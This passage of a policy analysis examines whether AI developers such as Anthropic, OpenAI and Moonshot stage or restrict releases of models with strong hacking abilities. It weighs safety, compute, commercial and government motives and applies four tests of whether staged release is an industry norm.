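Google, Meta and xAI have accepted some outside checks on their models through testing agreements with the US government or the White House accord. Neither arrangement requires a company to give defenders early access, so signing one isn't evidence of staged release.

Axios reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. Meta announced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and the independent firm Artificial Analysis had tested versions of Gemini 4 by the end of that month. It is unclear whether any of the three reserved a version for approved defenders or gave them a model before the public.

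Unusually, Google benefits from a rival's restrictions. As a launch partner in Project Glasswing, it could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software. It is also helping to draft the common severity scale for jailbreaks. Neither activity requires Google to restrict its own models.

### Chinese developers

Moonshot and Z.ai don't vet the people who download their models. The closest either has come to a staged release was in August, when Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. This suggests that the reasoning behind staged release has influenced at least one Chinese developer. But like OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 in 2019, Z.ai's delay ends with a release that nobody can withdraw.

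A two-week delay could still help if defenders used the time. They would benefit most if Z.ai gave the model to software makers first or told them about the flaws it had found. Otherwise the delay only warns defenders that a strong model is coming. That may be enough for a well-staffed security team to bring forward some updates, but it does little for anyone else.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in UK tests, departs more clearly from staged release. Moonshot published the weights in November, the same month OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers and Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2 to approved users. Attackers can now use the open model for some of the work that the two American companies are trying to restrict.

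### Why companies restrict their models

A company that restricts a model for safety may also have other reasons, and its reasons affect how long the practice is likely to last. If the main reason is a shortage of chips, for example, the restriction should end once the company has enough.

Safety concerns best explain which abilities companies restrict. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public for programming and office work, but reserves Mythos 5 for approved users. OpenAI let everyone use Astra to patch code while a small group tested its more dangerous skills. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). This is the company's own account of its motives, but it fits these restrictions.

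A shortage of computing power may help explain why Anthropic gave only a small group access to Mythos Preview in April. The company may not have had enough chips to offer the model to everyone, and officials reportedly doubted that it could serve even another 70 organisations. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost only 40% as much as Mythos Preview had. A shortage can't explain why a customer could buy Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, because the two are the same underlying model at the same price and presumably need about the same computing power.

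Capacity probably also affected the order in which OpenAI's customers got Astra. Paying $200 a month doesn't make someone more trustworthy than paying $20. Giving the more expensive plans access first limits initial demand and rewards the customers who pay the most.

There is little sign in the prices that restricting a model lets a company charge more for it. Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI priced Astra the same as Fable 5 and 5.1, which suggests that competition affects its prices more than scarcity does. The commercial benefit may come instead from the customers that restricted models attract. Forlini reported that OpenAI considers defensive security sales a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. This gives OpenAI a reason to run a trusted-access programme, but also a reason to approve more customers than it would if it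 cared only about safety.

Staging can annoy customers as well. On Astra's first day, many subscribers had to wait for a model OpenAI had just advertised. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that Altman apologised and that OpenAI reset users' usage limits as compensation. If a one-day wait caused that much trouble, OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to avoid a 63-day one.

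Restricting Mythos Preview may have had the welcome side effect of making it harder for competitors to copy the model through distillation. But that doesn't explain the later split releases well, because they gave the public Fable 5, and competitors could collect its answers unless Anthropic's classifiers stopped them.

Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Its shares started trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced the training delay. The timing fits several explanations. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from a strong public product, and one that has just raised $81 billion can more easily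 afford to wait, whether or not its concern for safety is sincere.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly relies on reputation to spread good practices, an approach he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

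Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sceptical. He points out that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

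Government pressure explains the staged release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI accepted a 13-day preview at the White House's request but didn't want such previews to become routine. The pressure may have affected later releases too, since a company that has seen the government take a rival's models offline may restrict its next release without being asked. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis* that the industry doubted whether the government's voluntary review was really voluntary.

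Companies seem to restrict certain abilities mainly for safety, while computing power and sales explain more about who gets the general model first and how long everyone else waits. That would explain why the public's wait has almost disappeared while the restrictions on exploit-writing remain.

### Applying the four tests

| Developer | Restricts access by user? | Without government pressure? | Even when rivals don't? | Has any departure cost it? |
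|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Mostly | Yes so far, for its looser versions | No clear case |
| OpenAI | Yes | Mostly, but not for GPT-5.6 | Yes so far, for its Cyber models | No clear case |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No clear case |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | No clear case |

Of these seven developers, two clearly restrict access by user and two clearly don't. At least two of the other three, Google, Meta and xAI, would have to restrict access this way for it to be the majority practice. A narrower definition of "leading" would give a different result, because Anthropic and OpenAI have built most of the closed models that are strongest at cyberattacks, and both restrict access to them. But a norm that only these two companies follow no longer covers every model as capable as Mythos 5.

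There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI stage releases without government pressure. They restricted access to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber before Trump signed the June order, and OpenAI chose to delay Astra itself. The evidence is weaker if only the three waits before public release count. The government asked for one of them and another lasted a day, so Mythos Preview's is the only long wait that a company chose itself. Anthropic hasn't repeated it for any other model in the table.

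Both companies have also kept some restrictions while rivals released models more openly. Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public when OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to everyone in April. OpenAI delayed Astra within weeks of Kimi K3's release. Neither company has dropped the user checks on its most permissive security models since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. But that model came out at most five weeks ago, and Anthropic had already made its Mythos models much easier to get in October.

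Anthropic has been less willing to promise restraint. In February it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued in its revised policy, quoted by Axios, that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Johnson also read the November essay as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't hold back while competitors passed it. This view is reasonable, but a practice that companies follow only if their rivals do is fragile. The withdrawn promise was about training, though, and companies could still be willing to restrict access, because limiting an exploit-writing version to approved users loses them far fewer sales than withholding the whole model.

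Staged release does worst on the last test, whether developers are penalized for skipping it. OpenAI faced no obvious penalty for releasing GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic was still withholding a comparable model. Moonshot and Z.ai gained users who wanted a model that wouldn't refuse their requests, including Hugging Face during its emergency. The government took Fable 5 offline in June because of a reported weakness in its safeguards, not because Anthropic had skipped a stage. It also took Mythos 5 offline, even though only approved users had access to it.

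So far, the companies that restrict their models have borne the clearest costs. OpenAI had to compensate impatient subscribers, and Anthropic postponed launches that could have earned it money. Amodei's Race to the Top could eventually reverse this if enough recruits and customers prefer a company that stages its releases, but he gives no example of a rival adopting staged release for that reason.
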